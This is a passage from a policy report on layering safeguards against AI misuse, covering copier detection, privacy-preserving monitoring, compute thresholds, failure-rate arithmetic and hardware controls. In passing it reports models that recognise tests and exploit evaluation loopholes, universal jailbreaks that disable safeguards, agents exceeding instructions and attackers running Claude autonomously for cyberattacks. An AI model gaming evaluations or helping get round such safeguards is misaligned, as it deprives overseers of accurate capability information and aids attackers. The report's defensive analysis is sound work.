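6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 5.4 × 10²² operations

This is about 1/370 of the threshold Egan and Heim suggested for customer checks. A cluster of 700 H100s, just too small to trigger the remote-access rule, could finish in about 22 hours at full speed. The company would need a capable model to start from, and building one takes far more computing, so chip limits would still slow it down. But only the firms that handle the answers can notice the copying.

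The three agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum use. They also recommend comparing signals with cloud platforms and resellers, because a copier that one firm blocks will turn up at another. Finally, they recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the copies are worth less.

The last of these could undermine early access for defenders. A hospital's security team that opens an account during an attack and runs dozens of agents at once also goes straight to maximum use. If the developer mistakes the team for a copier and secretly gives it worse answers, the team may act on them. According to the agencies, copiers test the quality of the answers they receive, so they are better protected. Developers should exempt vetted defenders from altered answers, and openly refuse or slow down other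 suspicious users.

Sharing signals may also need government backing. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up its own safety body, INPO, to pressure badly run plants. Gunningham and Sinclair recount that after five years of frustration with a few laggards, INPO turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. A reseller that profits from copiers' traffic may be just as hard to persuade.

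### Privacy and detection

Some business customers use hosted models under a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. A law firm or hospital has good reasons to want this. But the provider then has to screen each request in isolation, so it can miss a long attack made up of requests that each look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

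Anthropic tries to solve this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it released as a public beta in November 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.
2. Automated systems search the stored conversations for patterns of misuse across requests.
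3. When they find a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates.

Pogorelec reports that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations, and that nobody uses them to train models. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within its systems. Customers pay for the storage.

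The design works best when the customer is honest and the problem is caused by someone else, such as an employee, an intruder with a stolen key, or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. Such a customer wants to know about the problem and can check its own records to see what happened. The design might shorten incidents like the ShinyHunters affiliates' three-week use of a stolen key.

The monitoring offers much less protection against a dishonest customer. The dating-app studio would have been unlikely to investigate an alert about its own fraud. For such customers, the monitoring is useful only if alerts also reach someone who can end their access, or if the developer has vetted them beforehand. A developer should therefore offer zero retention only to customers whose identity and business it has checked, and withdraw it from those who switch off the monitoring or ignore serious alerts.

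The new system may not solve every conflict between privacy and other measures. Anthropic's vetting programme for security work depends on human review of safety flags. The new safeguards don't provide that review on Bedrock, because staff at both companies still can't read the conversations. An attacker could also spread an operation across keys stolen from many customers, leaving only a small part of it in each customer's storage. Catching that would require comparing alerts across customers, which may be possible without sharing conversations because the alerts don't contain any.

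### Training a model and running it

Some laws use the amount of computation in a model's training as a sign of how dangerous the model might be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither attaches any duty to inference, the computation a model uses when it answers.

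This lets developers get around the thresholds by using less computation in training and more when the model answers. The model can try a problem many times, reason for longer, or combine the results of several runs. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would need 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it used more computation on each answer. On 4,000 H100s at full speed, that would cut training from 293 days to about three. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the longer training run would trigger a full customer check, but the shorter one would not trigger even a warning.

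An attacker gains more from running a model many times if they can quickly recognise a good answer. Suppose a model writes a working exploit once in 500 attempts. In 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, and the attacker can run each exploit on a test machine to see which one works. A small group with 1,000 plans for making a pathogen has no such quick test and would have to try them in a laboratory. More computation at use is therefore a more immediate concern for network attacks than for biology.

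Those 1,000 attempts need little hardware. If the model has 100 billion parameters, uses about two operations per parameter for each token, and produces 5,000 tokens per attempt, the attempts take about 10¹⁸ operations in total. A server with eight H100s could do that in about two minutes at full speed, and probably within an hour in practice. A compute provider would see nothing unusual. If a million users did the same, the total would be 10²⁴ operations, as much as the shorter training run, and the provider would certainly notice. Metering the computation used to run models can therefore identify a large service but not a single attacker.

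Ansari builds on this trade-off with a "conditional substitution principle", published in September 2026, which concerns rules rather than computation. It describes when controls on running a model can give about the same coverage as controls on hardware, and when they have to replace rules on training that have failed.

Ansari assesses 20 controls on running models and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. However, Ansari assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has low to medium skill. No control is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Retraining a model also removes its built-in safeguards, although an outside platform's controls can survive. One researcher assigned the ratings, and a second agreed exactly on five of the seven that both rated, so individual ratings are less certain than the overall pattern.

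Rules on training and rules on use therefore reinforce each other more than they overlap. If legislators repealed a training threshold because developers now monitor their users, they would miss a state that trains a model and runs it on its own chips. A training threshold alone would miss models that needed little training but make up for it by using more compute when they run.

A package of measures can cover both stages, training a model and running it, in several ways. When developers test for dangerous capabilities, they should let the model work for as long as a determined attacker could run it, because a test with one attempt per task may miss an exploit that appears on the five-hundredth. They can also limit how many times an unverified user may attempt the same risky task. The remote-access rule already covers both stages, because it counts chip capacity whether the chips are used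 to train a model or run one.

Customers are harder to check when they use a model than when they train one. A training customer usually signs a large contract, whereas a hosted model receives vast numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes more on privacy than monitoring a training run. A government that shifts its attention from training to use will therefore face the conflict between monitoring and privacy that Anthropic's new safeguards are meant to ease.

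### Signs of a bad interaction

A designer can't foresee every effect, so someone should review the grid once the measures are running. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists known weaknesses of making firms police their clients. The firms may try harder to avoid blame than to prevent wrongdoing, they are paid by the clients they are supposed to watch, and several of them often work on the same deal. The table lists signs of these weaknesses, and of the problems in the cases above, that a reviewer can look for.

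| Sign | What may be wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One firm blocks more misuse while similar activity grows elsewhere | Displacement | Compare dates and methods across developers, including those with weak safeguards |
| Many customers sit just below a threshold | They are splitting projects to avoid a check | Look for shared owners, payments or network links |
| Honest specialists move to uncontrolled models | Safeguards are undermining defence | Ask security teams and biologists which models they use, and why |
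| Each firm says another firm makes the check | A gap between gatekeepers | Ask each firm to write down what it assumes the others do |
| A measure needs data that a contract or privacy law forbids | One measure disables another | Trace the data from collection to the person who acts on it |
| Reports rise but investigations don't | Firms are protecting themselves from blame | Follow a sample of reports to their outcome |
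| The largest customers get the most exceptions | The firm depends on those it checks | Compare refusal rates by customers' spending |
| Two checks flag almost the same cases | Duplication | Switch one off for a low-risk group and see what gets through |

Each of these could have another explanation. For instance, misuse may rise at a second developer because it is growing everywhere, not because the first developer's safeguards pushed people there. Timing helps to distinguish the two. If the same methods appear at the second developer within hours of a ban at the first, displacement is the more likely explanation.

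Gunningham and Sinclair recommend acting on a warning well before the harm becomes unacceptable. Australia set the trigger for its chemical quotas well below the limit in its international commitments, to leave time to correct a failure. Similarly, a developer could tighten its account checks when suspected copying doubles, instead of waiting for a rival to publish a model with the copied abilities.

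The first serious attempt to misuse a pandemic pathogen may come without warning, so the reviewer has to test directly whether firms alert one another. One team tested a single supplier by having a fragment of Ebola DNA delivered to a shared office. A fuller test would use one false identity to approach a model developer, a design-tool host and several DNA suppliers, with government permission and harmless sequences, and record which of them warned the others.

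## Estimating what the whole package prevents

A test with one false identity can show whether firms warn one another. A government choosing between stricter model safeguards and better DNA screening also needs to know how many attempts the whole package would stop, and which of the two changes would stop more. A few lines of arithmetic can give a rough estimate. All the numbers in the worked example are invented.

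### Barriers that fail independently

Suppose that small groups try to make a pathogen and face three barriers. The developer of a hosted model refuses dangerous requests but misses 20% of attempts. Its account monitoring misses 50%, and a DNA supplier's screening misses 10%. If the barriers fail independently, the share of attempts that pass all three is the product of the three misses:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

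Multiplying the failure rates of several mediocre barriers makes the combination look very strong. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme example in which five techniques that each fail 1% of the time all fail together only once in ten billion times, if their failures are independent.

The barriers are rarely independent, because a group skilled enough to beat the first is probably better than average at beating the others. A more careful estimate uses the share of attempts each barrier misses among those that have already passed the earlier ones. If refusals miss 20% of attempts, monitoring misses 80% of those that got past the refusals, and screening misses 30% of those that got past both, then 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30, or 4.8%, of attempts get past all three.

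### Shared failure

A shared failure occurs when a single cause defeats several barriers at once. Nuclear engineers call this a "common cause failure", and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists independence between layers among the principles these engineers use to guard against it.

In the example, the cause is a stolen identity. A group that takes over a real virologist's accounts can unlock the model with the virologist's credentials. Its questions look like normal work to the monitoring system, and the DNA supplier finds a genuine laboratory with a genuine approval. Suppose this happens in 5% of attempts and defeats every barrier. The other 95% face the three barriers as before:

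0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or 5.95%

Nearly six times as many attempts now pass, and most of them use a stolen identity. With a fourth barrier that missed only 10% of attempts but accepted the same stolen identities, 5.1% of attempts would still pass.

Barriers can share other weaknesses too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If a developer's classifier and a DNA supplier's customer check run on similar models, a forged research plan that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. A designer should therefore check which AI model, identity service and list of dangerous sequences each barrier uses, and treat any that several barriers share as a possible common point of failure.

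### Attempts that avoid the developer

Now suppose that 40% of attempts use an open-weight model. The developer's two barriers do nothing against these, so only the DNA screening remains, and stolen identities defeat it as often as before:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, or 14.5%

The total is the average of the two routes, weighted by how many attempts take each:

0.60 × 5.95% + 0.40 × 14.5% = 9.37%

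The whole calculation fits in one formula. Let *f* be the share of attempts with a shared failure, *d* the share displaced to an open-weight model, and *m₁*, *m₂* and *m₃* the misses of the three barriers:

*share that passes* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × [(1 − *d*) × *m₁* × *m₂* × *m₃* + *d* × *m₃*]

### Comparing three improvements

Suppose the government can afford to halve one of the weaknesses.

| Change | Hosted-model attempts that pass | Open-weight attempts that pass | All attempts that pass |
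|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.95% | 14.5% | 9.37% |
| Refusals miss 10% instead of 20% | 5.48% | 14.5% | 9.09% |
| DNA screening misses 5% instead of 10% | 5.48% | 9.75% | 7.19% |
| Stolen identities occur in 2.5% of attempts instead of 5% | 3.48% | 12.25% | 6.99% |

The ranking reflects how many attempts each measure can affect. Of 10,000 attempts, 937 get through: 500 with stolen identities, 380 using open-weight models, and 57 by getting past all three barriers. Better refusals can reduce only the 57, so halving their misses stops about 28 more attempts. Halving the misses in screening reduces both the 57 and the 380, and stops about 218 more. Halving the number of stolen identities removes 250 of the 500, but about 12 of those attempts would still get through by the other two routes, so the gain is about 238.

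Better screening ranks above better refusals whenever some attempts use an open-weight model, because screening covers both routes. But the order of the top two measures depends on the invented numbers. Better screening would come first if fewer than 4.6% of attempts involved stolen identities.

Stricter refusals could even backfire. If they pushed the share of attempts using open-weight models from 40% to a little over 43%, the package would let through as many attempts as before.

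The developer's refusals still help. Without them, 11.65% of attempts would pass instead of 9.37%. Without the DNA screening, 48.7% would pass. Refusals are worth most during the lead time, while no open-weight model has the dangerous ability. During that period *d* is zero, so halving the misses of either barrier has the same effect.

### From attempts to harm

An attempt that passes every barrier can still fail in the laboratory. A fuller estimate multiplies four terms:

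*expected harm* = attempts × share that passes × chance of success after passing × harm per success

This estimate uses three invented inputs: ten attempts a year, a 1% chance of success for each attempt that gets past the measures, and a million deaths per success. With these inputs, the package leaves an expected 9,370 deaths a year. Halving the stolen identities would prevent about 2,400 of those deaths.

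Deterrence reduces the first term. Deterring one group in four would reduce misuse about as much as halving the stolen identities if the deterred groups were typical, but they may not be. Amateurs who fear being caught are also the most likely to be stopped by the barriers, so the remaining groups would get through more often than average. The formula also counts attempts rather than groups, and a group that tries repeatedly has a higher than 9.37% chance of succeeding.

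Severity is harder to handle, because an average can obscure the outcomes that matter most. Frequent thefts of modest sums and a rare attack that shuts down a power grid could have the same expected cost. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and that modellers should estimate extreme losses separately.

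Each added barrier makes it more likely that an honest user will be wrongly stopped. If the three barriers wrongly stop 2%, 1% and 3% of honest users (again, invented figures), someone who must pass all three has a 5.9% chance of being stopped at least once. That is nearly the sum of the three rates, whereas the share of misuse that gets past every barrier is the product of their miss rates and so shrinks with each one. A designer should therefore weigh each improvement's extra false alarms against its gain. If halving the refusals' misses also doubled their false alarms, the package would stop 28 more attempts in 10,000, but the share of honest users wrongly stopped would rise to 7.8%.

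### What published risk models offer

The most detailed public attempt at such estimates covers cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by researchers at SaferAI and elsewhere, models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

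The researchers split the chance of success into steps, such as breaking in and moving through the network. They estimated the chance of each step given success at the one before, so they didn't have to assume that the steps were independent. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts estimated how AI systems with given test scores would change each term, then discussed and revised their answers. This was slow because each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, so for the other eight models the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. A computer then drew values at random from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

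The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models. No single term drove the increase across all nine. In the ransomware case, where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase, and the estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think the models can help rank priorities.

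These models leave out most of what a package would change. The researchers didn't include defenders' responses, and they assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. They suggest adding a term for the chance that an attacker gets such access, which would reflect the effect of a developer's refusals and account checks.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the harm AI adds by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a hosted service, lower for vetted access, and can be higher for open weights. For a model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, the paper calculates that vetting would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies added harm of roughly $67 billion a year under public access.

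Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and present the result as a target for auditors. It also scales with their estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses without AI, $500 billion a year, for which the plausible range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They tried the same method on biology and found the evidence too thin to support a number. They also name the safeguard data that auditors would need, several of which correspond to terms in the worked example:

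| Invented number | Evidence that could replace it |
|---|---|
| Misses of the developer's refusals | Tests by outside attackers on each model, since results differ widely between developers |
| Misses of account monitoring | The share of planted suspicious accounts that monitoring fails to flag |
| Misses of DNA screening | Test orders to suppliers; the 97% detection rate for AI-redesigned proteins covers only one kind of disguise |
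| Stolen identities | How often customer checks accept false identities, and how often thieves take over genuine accounts |
| Share using open-weight models | Police and company investigations that record which model each attacker used |

The last row will be the hardest to fill, because developers mostly see the attackers who stayed with hosted models.

### A safety case for one developer's safeguards

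A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes such arguments and risk models as complementary, since a safety case can use a model's results as evidence. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how this could work for an imaginary developer worried about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The method has four steps:

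1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many succeed against the hours spent. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time.
3. Experts estimate how many attempts occur each year, how much damage a success does, how long novices would persist, and how their chance of success grows with time.
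4. The developer lengthens each attempt by the time needed to evade the safeguards, recalculates the risk, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system.

The estimate can include deterrence by counting how many people would persist despite the extra time that safeguards add. In an invented example, a novice using an unprotected model has a 10% chance of success after three months, and evading the safeguards adds two months. If half of all novices would persist for three months but only a fifth would persist for five, the safeguards reduce the share who reach that 10% chance from 50% to 20%, even if anyone could evade them given enough time.

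Clymer and colleagues also simulated a shared failure, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because novices need time to use the answers. A developer that can fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. A one-month response would be far too slow for an attack that takes days.

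Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally more useful than no model. Some of its assumptions are false, such as a fixed number of misuse attempts each year, and they propose choosing values that err towards overstating the risk. The safety case covers only one developer, but the model can include other firms' measures, which would lower either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does.

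### What experts expected

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if governments also required AI developers to keep model weights closed and protect against jailbreaks, and required DNA suppliers to carry out screening.

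Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that the package removes nearly nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. But they assume that the most capable models stay closed, which largely removes displacement. In the worked example, setting *d* to zero lowers the share that passes from 9.37% to 5.95% without improving any barrier. A package that leaves open-weight models alone should therefore prevent less than the forecasters expected.

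Such forecasts can also be badly wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial of novices. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The median was 40% among virologists and 16% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Experts have also underestimated AI. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

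An expert survey from 2024 asked about combinations of measures without asking for probabilities. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 specialists, of whom 76 completed the survey. They rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk, including attacks on critical sectors and biological weapons, and each picked the ten they thought would work best together. Almost two-thirds included outside audits of models before release. Seven other measures each appeared on more than 40% of the lists:

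- incident reporting and sharing of security information;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- risk assessments before release;
- company structures for managing risk, such as board committees;
- limits on risk or capability, set by a third party, that would halt development or release;
- filters on what goes into and comes out of a model;
- outside review of how companies test.

Only the filters block a misuser's request directly. Most of the other measures would help firms or regulators find and correct weak safeguards, so in the formula they would reduce how much other barriers miss rather than count as barriers themselves.

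The survey is useful as a record of what these specialists thought in August 2024. All 27 measures fall on AI developers, so it provides no evidence about the balance between developers, cloud companies and DNA suppliers. Uuk and colleagues asked participants to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and competently supervised, and did not ask them to weigh costs. Only 7.9% of participants worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. Some participants said they needed specific scenarios to judge the measures properly. Counting how often each measure appears on a top-ten list also can't show which measures should be combined, because two popular measures might stop the same attempts.

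About 9% of survey participants thought customer checks were technically infeasible, the highest figure for any measure. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run vetting programmes that depend on such checks, so that part of the survey is out of date.

### The objection of false precision

Critics worry that officials will treat a figure such as 9.37% as a measurement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that the available data justified complex models. Extra detail can give a "false sense of accuracy" when the inputs are guesses. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Modelling the relationships between inputs is demanding, though, because five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. Nobody can check the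 totals against experience, because the catastrophes being modelled have not happened.

Jackson and colleagues still defend the use of numbers. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage but both rank one measure as preventing more than another, and that shared ranking may matter more to a decision than an accurate total. Explicit numbers also let critics point to the input they dispute.

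The defence is sound if the designer tests how much the ranking depends on the guesses. In the worked example, better screening beats better refusals at any level of displacement above zero, so a government could act on that result without knowing the true figures. It could be less confident in choosing between better screening and fewer stolen identities, because a small change in one guess reverses their order. The sensible next step would be to find out how often attackers use stolen identities.

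Agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't all leave out the same thing. Models that leave out the open-weight route would all show the same benefit from halving what refusals miss as from halving what screening misses, since either change lowers the share that passes from 5.95% to 5.48%. A government that relied on these models might choose whichever change was cheaper and reduce misuse very little.

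A risk model also does not need to be as good to rank measures as it does to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release. To make the release decision, a regulator needs an upper limit on the risk. Workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect give a lower limit, because they cover only some of the routes to harm.

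## Testing the assumptions the package depends on

A package of measures, like a risk model, can have gaps because its designer took something for granted. Limits on chips rest on the assumption that dangerous models need many chips, and customer checks rest on the assumption that the person who passes the check is the one who uses the account. A designer who writes these assumptions down can decide in advance what would show that one has failed and what to do then.

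*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) does this for a different goal, keeping governments able to halt the development of advanced AI. It lists 15 ways of losing that ability and marks which ones cause or worsen others. For example, better training methods make untracked chips more dangerous because each chip can do more. Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each failure. A country that refuses inspections may later allow them, but researchers can't unlearn a more efficient training method. The fallback for an irreversible failure has to be ready before the failure happens.

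### Finding a dangerous ability first

Developers use test results to decide on staged release, tiered access and safeguards, so these measures come too late if attackers discover an ability before the developer does. The main cases of 2026 are encouraging because Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before offering it to anyone, and OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical before release.

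But testing is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Attackers may also already have part of such an ability. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the security company AISLE gave small open-weight models the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, and the models recovered much of the same analysis.

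*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, cautions against concluding from AISLE's results that a cheap model would find the same flaws if told to search a large program. AISLE's researchers also accept that building a working attack might take a model as strong as Mythos Preview. The assumption therefore holds fairly well for complete attacks and less well for parts of an attack. The safest fallback is to treat a model as dangerous when tests can't rule out the ability, as several developers did with biology in 2025.

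### Falling compute needs

Training thresholds and checks on large cloud customers work only while dangerous abilities need a lot of compute. Researchers can measure how fast that compute requirement falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models of nearly equal ability and looks for those that used less training compute than any earlier model in the group. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls about sixfold a year for modern models. Barnett gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold.

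Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how long it would take before a model with the same ability could be trained within each of two lower limits. The first is the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The second is 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which 700 H100 chips could perform in a month at full speed. That is just too few chips to trigger the US remote-access rule.

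| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months until below the EU threshold | Months until 700 H100s could do it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 44 |
| 6 times | 15 | 27 |
| 60 times | 7 | 12 |

These figures may overstate efficiency gains for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on scale. Frontier developers gained by factors in the tens of thousands, while smaller ones gained at a rate much closer to that of ordinary hardware improvements. If that is right, limits on large-scale compute would also slow the discovery of better methods.

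But neither the pathogen group nor the data thieves need to train a model. Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the best models from six to twelve months earlier. Small models are often tuned to benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer.

As Bernardi and colleagues argued, limits on the most advanced models can last longer than limits on a fixed level of ability. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that preventing misuse requires the shorter-lived kind of limit, since helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability. A package against misuse should therefore base duties on tested abilities and use compute only to decide whom to test.

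### What hardware controls can do today

Some proposals would enforce compute rules through the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 such mechanisms, including some that act on data centres and supply chains, and rated how close each is to working. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; monitoring of power use; inspection of data centres; cutting off cloud customers; export controls |
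| Near term | Customer checks that work across providers; locating chips by signal timing; a register of chips |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips; proof of how a developer trained a model; remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments sign cryptographically |

Locating chips is the most promising near-term idea. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

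A control's rating can also depend on who is trying to get around it. Software that uses power and network use to distinguish AI training from other computing has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

Existing policies depend on abilities that governments don't have. The EU's threshold depends on reliable measurement of training compute, but regulators rely on developers' own reports. Export controls depend on officials being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips to get the same computing power. Ansari finds that the controls provide none of these abilities. Lawmakers should therefore fund the missing technology before writing rules that depend on it.

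Time is short for that research. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work began in 2026, they would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. By 2032 on Ansari's pessimistic view, or 2036 on the optimistic one, chip manufacturing might no longer be concentrated enough to impose such designs. One person assigned the ratings, and they are based on published work, so secret projects could be further along. Since compute rules barely affect the pathogen group, this research belongs mainly in packages aimed at states.

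### Gains without a new model

Developers test a model, decide how to release it, and then leave it largely unchanged. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call rules built around testing and release "model-level governance". They argue that such rules weaken as more progress comes from non-model gains, which are improvements that don't depend on a better underlying model. They describe three main kinds of non-model gains.

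Inference gain comes from using more computation on each answer. With one such technique, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Systems gain comes from the software around a model, often called a scaffold. A scaffold can give the model tools, store its notes and divide work among several copies of it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, an agent that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw.

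Asset gain comes from something the tester doesn't have, such as classified weapons data, unpublished flaws or a restricted laboratory. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Few people hold such assets, so asset gain matters mostly for states.

A test can miss all three. For example, a developer might test a model in March with its own scaffold, and the model might fail to complete a network attack. If a programmer publishes a better scaffold in June, a criminal could use it with the same model in July to break into a company. The weights and training compute would be the same as in March, so nothing would have crossed a threshold and no rule would require a new test.

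In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had set up Claude to run cyberattacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic found that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Anyone can download free tools, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of the scaffold, the software that lets a model carry out attacks autonomously.

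Goemans and colleagues accept the objection that a scaffold is limited by the capabilities of its model, and that many famous demonstrations used frontier models. They want to add to model-level rules, not replace them. They argue that more people can reach a dangerous result as the models available to everyone improve. Nine of the paper's eleven contributors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators moved some duties from developers to other firms. But Anthropic's cases also support the argument, since the attackers did serious damage without the company's strongest models.

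The paper's most practical proposal is that testers find out what an attacker with a stated budget could get out of a model in a stated time, rather than look for everything the model could ever do. For the data thieves, the test might assume $10,000, a month and the best scaffold on the internet. The developer would repeat the test when a better scaffold appears, and a firm whose product greatly increases a model's abilities would have to test the product too.

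Cloud companies could help detect misuse by combining weak signals. A sudden rise in computing use or a single alarming request is weak evidence on its own, but a provider might reasonably inspect selected records when both occur and the customer has no verified reason for them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet examined in depth whether this would be legal, affordable or technically workable.

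### The person behind the account

Tiered access and cloud KYC depend on the person who opened an account being the one who uses it, but identity checks confirm only who opened it. Resellers sell access to other people, and some run professional gateways with uptime monitoring, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would require a government ID and a live selfie from some new users. This makes bulk registration harder, but one person can still pass the check and let a hundred others use the account. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic may ban accounts even after verification, such as for repeated policy violations.

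Someone with a genuine identity can also have a bad purpose. In Anthropic's September report, an attacker who had broken into and extorted two companies claimed to have collected payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from them through HackerOne, a site where companies reward people who report security flaws. An honest bug hunter might offer the same kind of payment record as proof of good standing.

Developers can test whether verification prevents resale by buying access from resellers and tracing the accounts that supply it. If most of those accounts are verified, verification does little to prevent resale, and developers can fall back on monitoring account activity and using short-lived keys.

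### Theft and leakage

All the safeguards on a hosted model depend on nobody else having a copy. The misuse in Anthropic's September report took place on Anthropic's own service. This is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen the weights, because Anthropic could not see a stolen copy running on someone else's machines.

The size of a model's weights offers little protection against a capable thief. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte, and the ShinyHunters affiliates took more than that from a single technology company. A frontier developer presumably guards its weights far better than that company guarded its data. Weights can also leak through people the developer trusts. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model appeared online in 2023, a week after the company began giving it to researchers.

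Others can copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction" process. The flaw let them move a model's reasoning traces, the working it produces before answering, from one model to another. A rival could use such traces to make distillation cheaper.

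Nobody can recall stolen weights, and Barnett thinks it may be infeasible to prove that every copy is gone. After a confirmed theft, the developer should act as if it had published the model that day. It should give defenders full access at once and warn the owners of likely targets.

### Gaps between jurisdictions

A national rule on models or cloud services depends on the assumption that customers can't easily get an equivalent from abroad. For hacking, this assumption holds for only a few months at a time, because the best open-weight models come from China and Epoch AI estimates that the latest one is six to seven months behind the frontier. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is closing its AI capability gap with the United States. Cloud customers can also switch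 to foreign providers.

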